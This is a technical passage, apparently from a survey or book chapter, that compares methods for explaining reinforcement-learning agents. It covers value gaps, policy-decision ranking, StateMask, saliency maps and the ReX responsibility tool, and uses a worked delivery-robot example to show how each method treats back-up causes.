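The worst action can distort the score. Suppose a car on an empty road has Q-values of 10 for staying in its lane, 9.9 for changing lanes, 9.5 for slowing down and −100 for steering into the barrier. The gap between the best and worst actions is 110, although the other three actions are almost equally good. The barrier runs along the whole road, so nearly every state gets a high score. Subtracting the average Q-value from the best gives 27.65, and subtracting the second-best gives 0.1. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their score may make little sense when an agent has many actions and would never consider the worst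 one. They suggest trying the variance of the Q-values instead.

### Summaries of an agent's behaviour

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm uses these gaps to choose clips for a short video of the agent. In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program ran the agent 50 times in simulation and kept the five states with the largest gaps. It showed each state in a clip of 40 steps, mostly from before that state, so that viewers could see how the agent got there. After choosing a state, the program ignored the next 50 states so that the clips did not overlap.

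The five largest gaps may all come from nearly identical situations. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the one with the larger gap.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents each time they picked the better agent.

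In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the beginning of the agent's play. They were 2.4 times as high as with randomly chosen clips, but this advantage was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of agents. In the second experiment, with 48 participants, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS only for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest pair to tell apart.

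Participants' confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. Amir and Amir suggest that people who watch a short summary can't tell what it has left out.

These experiments are good evidence that large gaps pick out moments worth watching. However, they measured whether people could recognise the better player, not whether the chosen moments decided the score. The gaps also come from the agent's own Q-values, which may be wrong. If an agent hasn't learned that a corridor is a trap, it may give similar values to entering and avoiding it, so the summary leaves out the decision that explains its failures. Amir and Amir propose combining the gaps of several agents to reduce this problem.

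### A value gap called responsibility

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, use the word "responsibility" for a value gap. Their robot explains its route by comparing each move with the alternatives. The responsibility of an action is

ζ(s, a) = ω(s, a) − min ω(s, a′), with the minimum taken over all actions a′ available in the state.

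Here ω(s, a) is the expected value of the next state.

In their example, a robot crosses a grid of 25 squares. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. From square 10 it can go east or south. The expected distance still to travel is 5.555 from the square to the east, 9.999 from the square to the south and 6.666 from square 10 itself. This gives

ω(east) = 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666 = 5.667

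ω(south) = 0.9 × 9.999 + 0.1 × 6.666 = 9.667

and the gap is 9.667 − 5.667 = 4. The move itself adds 1 to both distances, so including it would not change the gap.

South gets a responsibility of 4 and east gets 0, although the robot moves east. This is because the values are distances, so the lowest is best. If Chen and colleagues had used rewards equal to minus the distance, east would have scored 4 and south 0. Either way, the number measures how much longer the journey becomes if the robot goes the wrong way once and then takes the best route. It involves no contingency, so it is not a degree of responsibility in Chockler and Halpern's sense.

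The same gap determines which moves the robot explains. A square is "critical" if its gap exceeds a threshold the user chooses, and the robot can skip explaining moves from the other squares.

A study with 100 participants compared seven kinds of explanation on three maps. Adding the reason "because it leads to the shortest route" to a bare statement of the move increased trust and self-reported understanding. Explaining only the critical squares saved time but reduced understanding. Chen and colleagues conclude that their contrastive explanations increase understanding overall, although they report that combining all their factors did not have the predicted effect. Participants never saw the responsibility scores, so the study shows that people like being given a reason, but not that a value gap is the right way to choose one. The statistical test also treats the 2,100 ratings as independent,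 although each person gave 21 of them.

### The gaps for the two checks

The delivery robot example shows how much a value gap depends on the policy that the Q-values assume for later steps. The robot's return is 1 if it makes at least one check and 0 otherwise.

Under policy A, the robot always checks. If it skipped the first check, it would still check at the second checkpoint, so both actions at the first checkpoint have a Q-value of 1. At the second checkpoint the parcel is already secure, so both actions again have a Q-value of 1, and the value gap is 0 at both checkpoints.

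Policy B never checks. Checking at the first checkpoint would have saved the parcel, and skipping loses it because policy B also skips the second check. The value gap is 1 at both checkpoints.

A developer might use the Q-values of an optimal policy instead. An optimal robot that skipped the first check would check the parcel at the second checkpoint, so the gap at the first checkpoint is 0. If the parcel is still unchecked at the second checkpoint, it arrives only if the robot checks it there, so the gap is 1.

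| Episode | Q-values used | Gap at first checkpoint | Gap at second checkpoint | Degree of each decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, parcel arrives | Policy A's | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Policy B, parcel goes missing | Policy B's | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy B, parcel goes missing | Optimal policy's | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For policy A, the value gap misses both causes of the safe delivery because each check backs up the other. A value gap is a but-for test that also measures the size of the difference. It changes one decision and follows the policy for the rest, so it never tests the contingency in which the other check is missing.

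For policy B, the optimal Q-values assign all the importance to the last chance to save the parcel. This helps identify when the loss became unavoidable. But the first skipped check also made a difference, because this robot was never going to check later.

Value gaps are more useful than degrees of responsibility when the probability or size of a loss matters. In the earlier corridor example, driving fast loses the parcel only if the floor is wet, which happens one day in five. If the robot can't see the floor, the Q-values are 0.8 for driving fast and 1 for driving slowly, so the gap is 0.2. After a loss, the decision to drive fast has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the floor were wet only one day in a million, the degree would still be 1, but the value gap would shrink almost to nothing. If the parcel were instead worth a thousand times as much, the degree would again be 1, but the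 gap would grow to 200. These differences matter to a developer deciding which risk to fix first, but not to someone asking why yesterday's parcel was lost.

### Replacing many decisions at once

A program can also test decisions by replacing them and running the agent again. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, borrow a method from software testing called spectrum-based fault localisation. To find a bug, a program runs many tests and looks for lines of code that run more often in failed tests than in successful ones. Pouget and colleagues look for states in which following the policy goes together with success:

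1. Choose a simple default action, such as repeating the previous action.
2. Run the agent many times. When it first visits a state in a run, decide at random whether to use the policy or the default action there, and keep to that choice for the rest of the run.
3. Mark the run as passed or failed, for instance by whether the return exceeds a threshold.
4. For each state, count the passed and failed runs in which the agent followed the policy there, and those in which it took the default action.
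5. Turn the four counts into a score and rank the states by it.

They combine four scoring formulas. One of them, the Ochiai formula, can be written as

score = K₊ / √[(K₊ + R₊) × (K₊ + K₋)]

K₊ and K₋ are the numbers of passed and failed runs that kept the policy's action in the state, and R₊ is the number of passed runs that replaced it. The paper prints the formulas in their bug-finding form, which gives high scores to whatever is associated with failure. Ranking the decisions that bring success requires swapping passed and failed runs, as in the version above.

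The method can detect back-up causes because it replaces several decisions in the same run. In an example with policy A, the default action is "skip the check", the program replaces each decision half the time, and the second checkpoint counts as one state whether or not the robot has already checked. In eight typical runs, the program keeps the first check four times, and all four runs succeed. It replaces the check in the other four, and two succeed. The first check scores 4/√(6 × 4), or 0.82, and so does the second. The corridor, where the robot has only one possible action, scores 0.61. Only the order of the scores is meaningful, since a state with no effect does not score 0.

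The result again depends on how the states are defined. If the program distinguishes a second checkpoint reached after a check from one reached without one, the unchecked version scores 1 and the checked version 0.71. The corridor after a check also scores 0.71, so the second check that the robot actually made ranks no higher than rolling down the corridor.

### How much return survives

Nobody knows the true ranking of decisions in a large task, so Pouget and colleagues test their rankings indirectly. They build a "pruned" policy that follows the original policy in the highest-ranked states and takes the default action everywhere else. If the ranking is good, the pruned policy should recover most of the original's return with few of its decisions.

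The table shows how much of the original policy was needed to recover 90 per cent of its return in six of the tasks. The random ranking orders the same states arbitrarily.

| Task | States kept, fault localisation | States kept, random ranking | Steps using the policy, fault localisation | Steps using the policy, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (finding a way through a wall) | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
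| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 48% | 94% | 92% | 91% |

CartPole is the most convincing case, because the agent needed its own policy for only about one step in five. The important states were those where the pole was close to falling. In MiniGrid, they were mostly states where the agent had to turn.

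The Atari results are weaker. The pruned policies reached 90 per cent of the original return in 17 of 23 games. In 13 of those 17, the original policy still chose at least 84 per cent of the actions, because the agent rarely visited the pruned states. In Space Invaders, the original policy still controls 93 per cent of the steps, so the pruned policy is not much simpler to watch, although Pouget and colleagues argue that pruned policies are much easier to understand. They also take the best of their four formulas at every point, which gives fault localisation a small advantage over a single random ranking.

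A better description of the states can help. When Pouget and colleagues replaced the general description of the Breakout screen with the positions of the ball and paddle, the share of steps using the policy fell from 54 to 41 per cent, but the share of states kept rose from 10 to 40 per cent.

The choice of default action also affects which decisions count as important. If a robot drives straight across a narrow bridge, repeating the previous action keeps it on the bridge, so none of its decisions there seems to matter. If the default is a random action, every step on the bridge may be important. Pouget and colleagues repeated their experiments with random actions as the default and got similar or slightly worse results in most games. These results show that the pruning works with either default, but they don't show that the same states rank highest under both.

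Another experiment compared a good and a bad policy for CartPole. In the top 10 per cent of states, the two chose the same action 80 per cent of the time, so they differed mostly in lower-ranked states. The most important decisions for an agent's success may therefore not explain why it does worse than another agent.

### Replacing one decision

McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replace the fault-localisation formulas with a direct measure of a decision's effect:

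C(s, a) = expected return with action a − expected return with a random action

Both returns are computed from the start of the episode, and the agent follows its normal policy at every other step. Helpful actions get positive scores and harmful ones get negative scores, whereas the gap used in HIGHLIGHTS doesn't distinguish good choices from bad ones.

This formula gives each check a score of 0 under policy A, so it misses both, as the but-for test does. Fault localisation, which McNamee and Chockler describe as non-causal, detects both checks because it sometimes removes them together. Under policy B, each skipped check gets −1/2 because a random choice would have saved the parcel half the time.

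McNamee and Chockler estimate the effect with a procedure similar to Pouget's, in which other decisions may also be random. This estimate can detect a back-up cause that the formula misses. They suggest that later methods could look for combinations of decisions.

McNamee and Chockler tested the ranking in 20 small grid worlds where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into lava. Policies pruned using the new ranking did about as well as those pruned using fault localisation. The two acknowledge that performance did not improve overall, but argue that the new scores are easier to interpret. Their argument is reasonable, since a difference in expected return has a clear meaning, unlike an Ochiai score.

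### Switching to another policy

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison* (Lee, 2022) measures the impact of a state s* by switching the agent's policy there. The agent follows its own policy until it first reaches s*, then follows a baseline policy for the rest of the episode. The impact of s* is the expected return without the switch minus the expected return with it, both measured from the start of the episode.

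A decision's impact equals the discounted chance of reaching the state multiplied by the difference between the two policies' values there. If the agent hardly ever visits the state, the decision has little impact even when that difference is large.

Lee's grid world has a goal worth 1, a lava square worth −1 and a small penalty for every step. A move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and sideways otherwise. The agent's policy takes a safe route, and the baseline takes the shortest path, which can lead past the lava. The table compares three scores for four squares. The Q-value difference is the expected return lost by following the baseline for one step, and the value difference is the expected return lost by following it from that square onwards.

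| Square | Q-value difference | Value difference | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the start | 0.038 | 0.191 | 0.029 |
| Two squares right of the start | 0.045 | 0.146 | 0.008 |
| Below the lava | 0.049 | 0.182 | 0.000 |
| Left of the lava | 0.066 | 0.081 | 0.008 |

The square below the lava has one of the largest value differences, but its impact rounds to 0 because the agent almost never ends up there. The square to the right of the start has the highest impact, although the agent usually reaches it only by slipping. Dividing its impact (0.029) by its value difference (0.191) gives a discounted chance of reaching it of about 15 per cent.

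Lee says the square left of the lava has the largest value difference, but in the printed numbers the square right of the start has a much larger one. By those numbers, the same square has both the largest value difference and the highest impact, so the example does not show that the new score changes which square ranks first. In a second example, from blackjack, two different states are each described as the one with the highest impact.

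Lee calculates the impact from how often the agent visits each state before and after reaching s*. These frequencies also show how a switch changes the chance of ending in the goal or the lava, which is probably more useful to a person than a difference of 0.029. The calculation works only for a limited number of states, though Lee suggests ways to extend it.

If the robot follows policy A and switches to the baseline, policy B, at the first checkpoint, it skips both checks and loses the parcel, so the first check has an impact of 1. Switching at the second checkpoint changes nothing because the parcel is already secure, so the second check has an impact of 0. The method detects a cause that the value gap misses, but it assigns all the credit to whichever check comes first.

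### Learning which steps don't matter

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second neural network to find the steps at which the agent's choice doesn't matter. At each step, this "mask" either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a different one at random. The mask learns to replace actions as often as it can without changing the agent's expected return. A state's importance is the probability that the mask keeps the agent's action there.

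In Pong, for example, the agent can move at random while the ball is flying towards its opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach its own paddle. Cheng and colleagues tell these moments apart using only the agent's observations and actions, not its Q-values.

The mask minimises the absolute difference

|expected return with the mask − expected return without it|

and a further condition makes it interfere at some minimum share of steps. Otherwise it could reach a difference of 0 by never interfering. The absolute value matters for agents that make mistakes. If a random action would do better than the agent's own choice, replacing it raises the return, so the mask has a reason to leave the bad decision in place and mark it as important. A mask that simply maximised the return would replace the bad decision and mark it as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues compared the two designs and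 found that the absolute difference gave more faithful explanations for poorly trained agents.

The mask can still miss decisions whose effects cancel out. If one decision gains ten points and another loses ten, replacing both may leave the expected return unchanged, so the mask can mark both as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

In ten games, StateMask's mask changed the expected return by 5.17 per cent on average and by 14.98 per cent at most. To test whether the steps rated important mattered, Cheng and colleagues went back to the stretch of each episode that a method rated most important, made the agent act at random there and let it finish the game normally. The return changed more for the stretches chosen by StateMask than for those chosen by three other methods. This test suits StateMask particularly well, because the mask was trained on the effects of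 random actions.

The researchers also attacked the agents at the 10 per cent of steps that each method ranked highest. In Pong, attacks guided by StateMask lowered the agent's winning rate by 84.9 percentage points. Attacks guided by EDGE, which fits a statistical model to recorded episodes, lowered it by 63.0 points. Attacks guided by the gap between the best and the average Q-value lowered it by 36.2 points, and those guided by the state's value alone lowered it by 0.4. In Connect 4, StateMask's lead over EDGE was about two points, which is less than the variation between runs.

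Cheng and colleagues cite HIGHLIGHTS as a source for ranking decisions by the state's value, but HIGHLIGHTS uses the difference between the best and worst Q-values. A state can have a high value even if every action in it is equally good, so the poor result for the state's value is not evidence against HIGHLIGHTS. The best-minus-average gap is much closer to the HIGHLIGHTS measure, and it did considerably better than the state's value in Pong.

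Retraining the agents from the important steps also raised their winning rates, but by less than 2.5 percentage points in each of the four games in the paper's main table. In a survey of 41 people, 71 per cent preferred StateMask's choice of important moments for a nearly optimal agent, and 59 per cent preferred it for a weaker one. Participants chose the explanation that best matched their intuition, so the survey doesn't show whether the explanations were correct.

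Later methods make the mask easier to train or use it for other purposes. *RICE* (2024) trains the mask with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and gives it a bonus each time it interferes. It reports similar accuracy with much faster training, and also restarts the agent from important states to help it improve. *MAGIC-MASK* extends the idea to teams of agents that share information about their masked states. In a related method, *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, 2023) trains a model to predict an episode's return from video, then looks for the frames that the prediction depends on. This does not require rerunning the agent, but a frame can help predict success without having contributed to it, such as one that shows a scoreboard with a large lead.

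A learned mask handles back-up causes arbitrarily. Under policy A, it can replace either check without losing the parcel, but not both. It may learn to protect either check and replace the other, and both solutions are equally good. The table shows how differently the methods treat these two decisions.

| Method | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 |
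| Value gap with policy A's Q-values | 0 | 0 |
| One random action, by McNamee and Chockler's formula | 0 | 0 |
| Fault localisation with the Ochiai formula, second checkpoint as one state | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Lee's switch to policy B | 1 | 0 |
| Learned mask | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |

If a developer scored decisions by the value gap or by single random actions and removed every decision that scored 0, the robot would lose parcels. Lee's scores and the learned mask would each keep one check, which is enough to deliver the parcel. These two methods are better suited to simplifying a policy than to explaining why the delivery succeeded, because the check they leave out was also a cause.

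### Scoring whole episodes

Value gaps can also rank entire episodes. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, multiply the gap in each state by a second factor and average the result over the episode:

importance of an episode = average of [maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)] × R(s, a)

They tried several versions of R, including how decisive the policy is in that state. The version they recommend is meant to measure how close the agent is to its goal:

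R = |V(s) / V(final state)|

The program picks the episode with the best result from among the highest-ranked ones and explains it by showing alternatives. At each step of that episode, the program forbids the action the agent took, makes the agent choose another, and then lets it follow its policy to the end. If all the alternatives turn out worse, the user can see why the agent acted as it did.

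The test used episodes from throughout training, so some were much better than others. In Lunar Lander, the five episodes ranked highest by the new score had an average return of 207 and lasted 319 steps. The five with the largest average value gaps had an average return of 117 and ran to the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a jointed arm up to a certain height, the top five episodes took an average of 68.8 steps when ranked by the new score and 70.0 when ranked by the plain gap, which is a very small difference for five episodes.

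These results show that the new score identifies successful episodes, which a developer could do by sorting episodes by return. They don't show that it identifies the decisions responsible for the success. The formula for closeness to the goal is also questionable in Acrobot, where the agent loses a point at every step. State values are therefore negative and grow in magnitude with distance from the goal, so taking their absolute value gives distant states a higher score than near ones.

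The alternatives are more useful as an explanation than the ranking. In both tasks, every alternative to the episode chosen by the new score had a worse result, while some alternatives to the episode chosen by the plain gap had better ones. But the method forbids only one action in each alternative, so it shares the but-for test's weakness and would miss both of the robot's checks under policy A. Clifford F and colleagues also found that their method offered less insight into a fully trained agent, because nearly all its episodes are equally good. They propose looking for the few critical states within one episode instead, which is close to what HIGHLIGHTS already does.

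All these methods look for important decisions in the agent's own behaviour, but a policy also depends on the episodes the agent learned from. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, describes an earlier method that removes some of these episodes, trains a smaller policy on the rest and attributes any change in behaviour to the missing ones. Back-up causes are a problem here too. If a hundred training episodes all taught the robot to check its parcel, removing one would change nothing. Removing a group of similar episodes could reveal their influence, though Clifford F and colleagues point out that such groups can be hard to interpret.

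## Saliency maps and responsibility for pixels

Agents that play video games often receive only the pixels on the screen, with no ready-made features such as "ball" and "paddle" that an explanation could score. The usual explanation of such an agent's action is a saliency map, a picture of the screen that marks the parts to which the agent's output is most sensitive. Saliency maps are much older and more widely used than responsibility scores for pixels, and the two often measure different things.

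### Gradients and blurring

The simplest saliency maps use gradients. For each pixel xᵢ, a program calculates

∂f(x)/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the network's output f changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. This is fast, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the pixels. But Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found the maps hard to interpret. Following a gradient tends to produce images that look like nothing the game could show, so a high score may not correspond to any meaningful change on the screen.

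Their own method blurs one small region at a time and measures how much the output changes. The altered frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M,

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The mask M is largest at the chosen point and falls towards 0 further away, so only the area around that point becomes blurred. The two scores for the region are

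policy saliency = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

value saliency = ½ [V(I) − V(I′)]²

Here π(I) is the list of scores that the network gives the actions before converting those scores into probabilities, and V(I) is its estimate of the return. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, gives the agent less information about the ball's position. Covering the ball with a grey square would also hide it, but would add edges and a colour that might affect the network's output.

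The agents saw frames of 80 by 80 pixels. Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel horizontally and vertically, which takes 256 blurred copies of each frame.

### What the maps revealed about Atari agents

The best evidence for the method comes from agents that Greydanus and colleagues deliberately trained to have a weakness. They added a row of dots at the top of the screen to show the move an expert agent would most likely make. They trained one set of agents to copy the expert with these hints, and a control set to copy it with random dots instead. Both sets played well, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The saliency maps showed a clear difference, because the agents with useful hints relied on the dots.

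They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout. The share who thought the control agent had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5 per cent without saliency maps to 58.1 per cent with them. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so watching the agents a second time may have helped a little, but the students generally said they had changed their minds because of the dots.

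The maps also helped the researchers find the cause of poor play. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents kept track of the corridors but not of the ghosts. The researchers therefore checked the reward and noticed that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it.

A low score is harder to interpret. In Pong, the map hardly marked the ball as it approached the agent's paddle. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball's path is predictable, so the agent needs little information about it from each new frame. That is plausible, but the ball may still have influenced the agent's action. The method blurs only the newest frame, and the network's memory may already hold enough information from earlier frames to act as a back-up. Blurring the ball in several frames in a row would test this.

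### Isolating the chosen action

Removing something from the screen can change the agent's prospects without changing its reasons for an action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a chess position in which White traps Black's rook and queen with a bishop. A white knight protects the bishop, so the move depends on the knight. The white queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White plays. Greydanus's method therefore marks the white queen as important. So does a method by Iyer and colleagues, which scores an object by how much the chosen action's Q-value falls when the object is removed.

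Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA, combines two measures. The first is specificity, which compares the chosen action a* with the alternatives. The program converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1,

P(s, a*) = exp Q(s, a*) / Σ exp Q(s, a),

and calculates how far the chosen action's share falls when a feature is removed, which turns state s into s′:

Δp = P(s, a*) − P(s′, a*)

If removing the queen lowers all the Q-values by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0.

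The second measure is relevance, which lowers the score of a feature that mainly affects the other actions. The program leaves out the chosen action and calculates the shares of the remaining ones, R(s, a) and R(s′, a). It then measures how much these differ:

D = Σ R(s′, a) × log [R(s′, a) / R(s, a)]

K = 1/(1 + D)

K is 1 if the other actions keep their relative shares and falls towards 0 as these change. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two measures:

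S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The following example has three possible moves with Q-values of 3, 1 and 1, and the agent chooses the first.

| Piece removed | New Q-values | Fall in the chosen move's Q-value | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 3, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

SARFA distinguishes the queen from the knight, but the fall in the Q-value does not. SARFA handles the pawn less convincingly. Removing the pawn only makes another move better, so it should get a low score by Puri and colleagues' criterion of relevance, but the relevance measure only lowers its score from 0.48 to 0.45. The scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change the agent's choices, but it would change the shares and therefore the scores.

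Puri and colleagues tested the maps with 40 skilled chess players, who each saw 15 puzzles.

| Saliency map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Compared with having no map, the players did better with SARFA and worse with either of the older methods. The paper's text describes Iyer's maps as slightly better than none, but the printed figures show the opposite. Evidently, a map that marks the wrong pieces can be worse than no map. In a separate comparison on 100 puzzles, SARFA's maps also came closest to three experts' judgments of which pieces mattered.

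These tests measure whether the map highlights the pieces that matter for the correct move. They are good tests of whether a map is useful for teaching chess, but an agent can also find a good move for reasons no expert would recognise.

### Why changing one region misses back-up causes

All these methods change one region of the screen, leave the rest as it was and look at the agent's output. Like Wang and colleagues' importance scores, they apply a but-for test without a contingency, so they miss back-up causes. When the car brakes for a red light and a pedestrian, either of which would be enough to make it brake, each gets a policy saliency of 0.

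A neural network's output may change slightly even when its action stays the same, for instance by favoring braking a little less. Suppose braking has a Q-value of 0, and each reason to brake lowers the Q-value of driving on by 10. With both reasons present, SARFA gives each a score of about 0.0001, which would be invisible on a map next to a region with a score of 0.6.

The perturbation also determines what a map can show. Blurring an empty stretch of road barely changes the image, so that stretch gets a score near 0. But if the light is green and the car drives on, the absence of a pedestrian is a but-for cause, because the car would have braked for one. Perturbations that only remove information can't show what would have happened if something else had been there.

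*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares several ways of changing the screen, including blurring and complete covering. It includes RISE, which covers random combinations of regions and can therefore detect back-up causes. A pixel's score is the agent's average output over the copies in which that pixel is visible. Suppose the program covers the light and the pedestrian independently, each half the time, and the output is 1 if the car brakes and 0 if it drives on. The car brakes whenever the light or the pedestrian is visible, so each scores 1. A patch of sky scores 3/4, because the car brakes in three quarters of the copies whether or not that patch is visible. As with Pouget and colleagues' ranking of decisions, only the order of the scores is meaningful.

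### ReX and approximate responsibility

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, use combinations of covered regions more systematically. Their program, ReX, scores the pixels of an image by an approximate degree of responsibility for the label that a classifier gives it. It needs no access to the inside of the network. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
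2. Make a masked copy for every combination of covered rectangles, usually by colouring them black, and record the classifier's answer for each copy.
3. Calculate a responsibility score for each rectangle.
4. Divide the rectangles with high scores into four again and repeat the calculation, until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all have the same score.
5. Start again with other random divisions, average the results and rank the pixels.
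6. Cover the whole image, then uncover the pixels in order of rank until the classifier gives its original answer.

The uncovered pixels form the explanation, and they are enough for the classifier to give the same label with everything else hidden. In Chockler and colleagues' experiments, explanations covered 3 to 5 per cent of the image on average, less than those of any other tool that works without access to the network.

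One example is a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. After a few rounds, the map has two peaks, one on each side of the person. After 100 rounds, the area around the rear tyre dominates, but the other peak is still there. Each area is a separate explanation of the label "bus", so this is a real image with a back-up cause. A test that covers only one area at a time could miss both, because the other area can still produce the label.

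ReX assumes that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible rectangles, which can fail if an important pixel is surrounded by unimportant ones. It also divides each piece's score equally among its pixels before averaging. The final map therefore ranks the pixels, but their values are no longer degrees of responsibility.

### Two rules for the braking car

The paper gives two rules for step 3, and they produce different results for the car with two reasons to brake. Suppose the light and the pedestrian are in separate parts of the image, and the car treats either one as absent when it is covered.

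The paper's definition starts from explanations, meaning minimal sets of visible parts that are sufficient for the original answer. A part's score is

1 / (size of the smallest explanation that contains it),

or 0 if no explanation contains it. The light alone is enough to make the car brake, so it forms an explanation of size 1 and scores 1. The pedestrian also scores 1.

The paper's algorithm uses 1/(1 + k). According to its text, k is the smallest number of covered parts in a copy where the answer is still the original one but changes once the part in question is covered too. In the original image, covering the light changes nothing, so k is not 0. With the pedestrian covered, the car brakes if the light is visible and drives on if not, so k is 1 and the light scores 1/2. The pedestrian scores 1/2 as well. (The printed pseudocode omits the condition that covering the part must change the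 answer. If the uncovered image counts as one of the copies, every part would then get a score of 1, even a patch of sky.)

The table includes a second car that brakes only if it detects both a red light and a pedestrian. Policy saliency here uses action probabilities.

| Car and situation | Part of the image | Policy saliency | ReX definition | ReX algorithm | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
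| Either is enough, both present | Light | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Either is enough, both present | Pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Either is enough, road clear | Light | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are needed, both present | Light | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are needed, both present | Pedestrian | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm matches Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility in all these cases. The definition gives almost the reverse scores when there are two causes, because it measures how close a part comes to being sufficient alone. It lowers a part's score if the part is sufficient only together with another, but not if the other part is also sufficient alone.

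In the paper's example of an image where two parts are both needed, each part scores 0.5, as the definition requires, but the printed algorithm would give each a 1. *You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) also describes ReX using the definition's rule, under which a part that is sufficient alone scores 1 and each part of a smallest sufficient set of five scores 1/5.

The choice can also affect the ranking. The car in the earlier example brakes for a red light, or for a wet road with another car close ahead. If all three are visible, the definition gives the light a responsibility of 1 and the other two 1/2 each, so the light ranks first. The algorithm gives all three 1/2. Someone who wants the smallest set of pixels that explains the braking would prefer the definition's ranking, but that ranking doesn't mean that the light was more decisive.

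### From classifiers to agents

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on photographs. Kelly and colleagues adapted it to object detectors, which self-driving cars use to locate people and vehicles. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses ReX on medical images. None of this work involves an agent that chooses actions, so it doesn't show how well ReX would explain a policy.

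Running the program on an agent would be straightforward in principle. A policy that picks one action for each screen works like a classifier, so the program would check whether the action, rather than the label, stays the same. But many Atari agents receive several frames at once, and covering the ball in only the newest frame would leave it visible in the others. Whoever runs the program would have to decide whether to cover a region in every frame. An agent with a memory would need its earlier frames covered too.

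The number of calls to the network is another practical problem. When the object detector YOLO found ten objects in an image, ReX needed about 2,071 calls for that image. Kelly and colleagues' faster version needed 271, which is close to the 256 blurred copies in Greydanus's method. It stops as soon as it finds a combination of parts that is enough for the original answer, and discards the rest. In one case, its explanation for the label "person" was the person's foot. With the braking car, it would keep whichever of the light and the pedestrian it tested first and discard the other, so its explanation would leave out the back-up cause.

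Masking an image can also create a state that cannot occur. Chockler and colleagues argue that pixels are causally independent, because covering one part of a picture doesn't change the rest, and a partly covered picture is still a valid picture. That is reasonable for someone asking which pixels a classifier uses. However, *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that virtually every masked copy ReX makes is unlike the images the network learned from. For an agent, hiding a pedestrian also differs from removing the pedestrian, because a car might brake for the black rectangle left on the road.

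### Changing the game itself

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) avoid artificial screens by changing the game's state and having the game render the new screen. They used this method to test claims of the kind researchers often make from saliency maps. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

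Three tests involved agents that play Breakout or Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. Each test used gradient maps, blurring maps and maps of whole objects.

In Breakout, a good player digs a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind them. The maps marked the tunnel strongly, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, and in other trials mirrored the bricks, the ball and the paddle. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the maps should have marked the tunnel just as strongly in its new position, but the strength depended on where the tunnel was. This refutes the claim that the agent recognised tunnels in general. The original tunnel may still have influenced the action in the original frame, because the agent could have learned to use tunnels in one place only.

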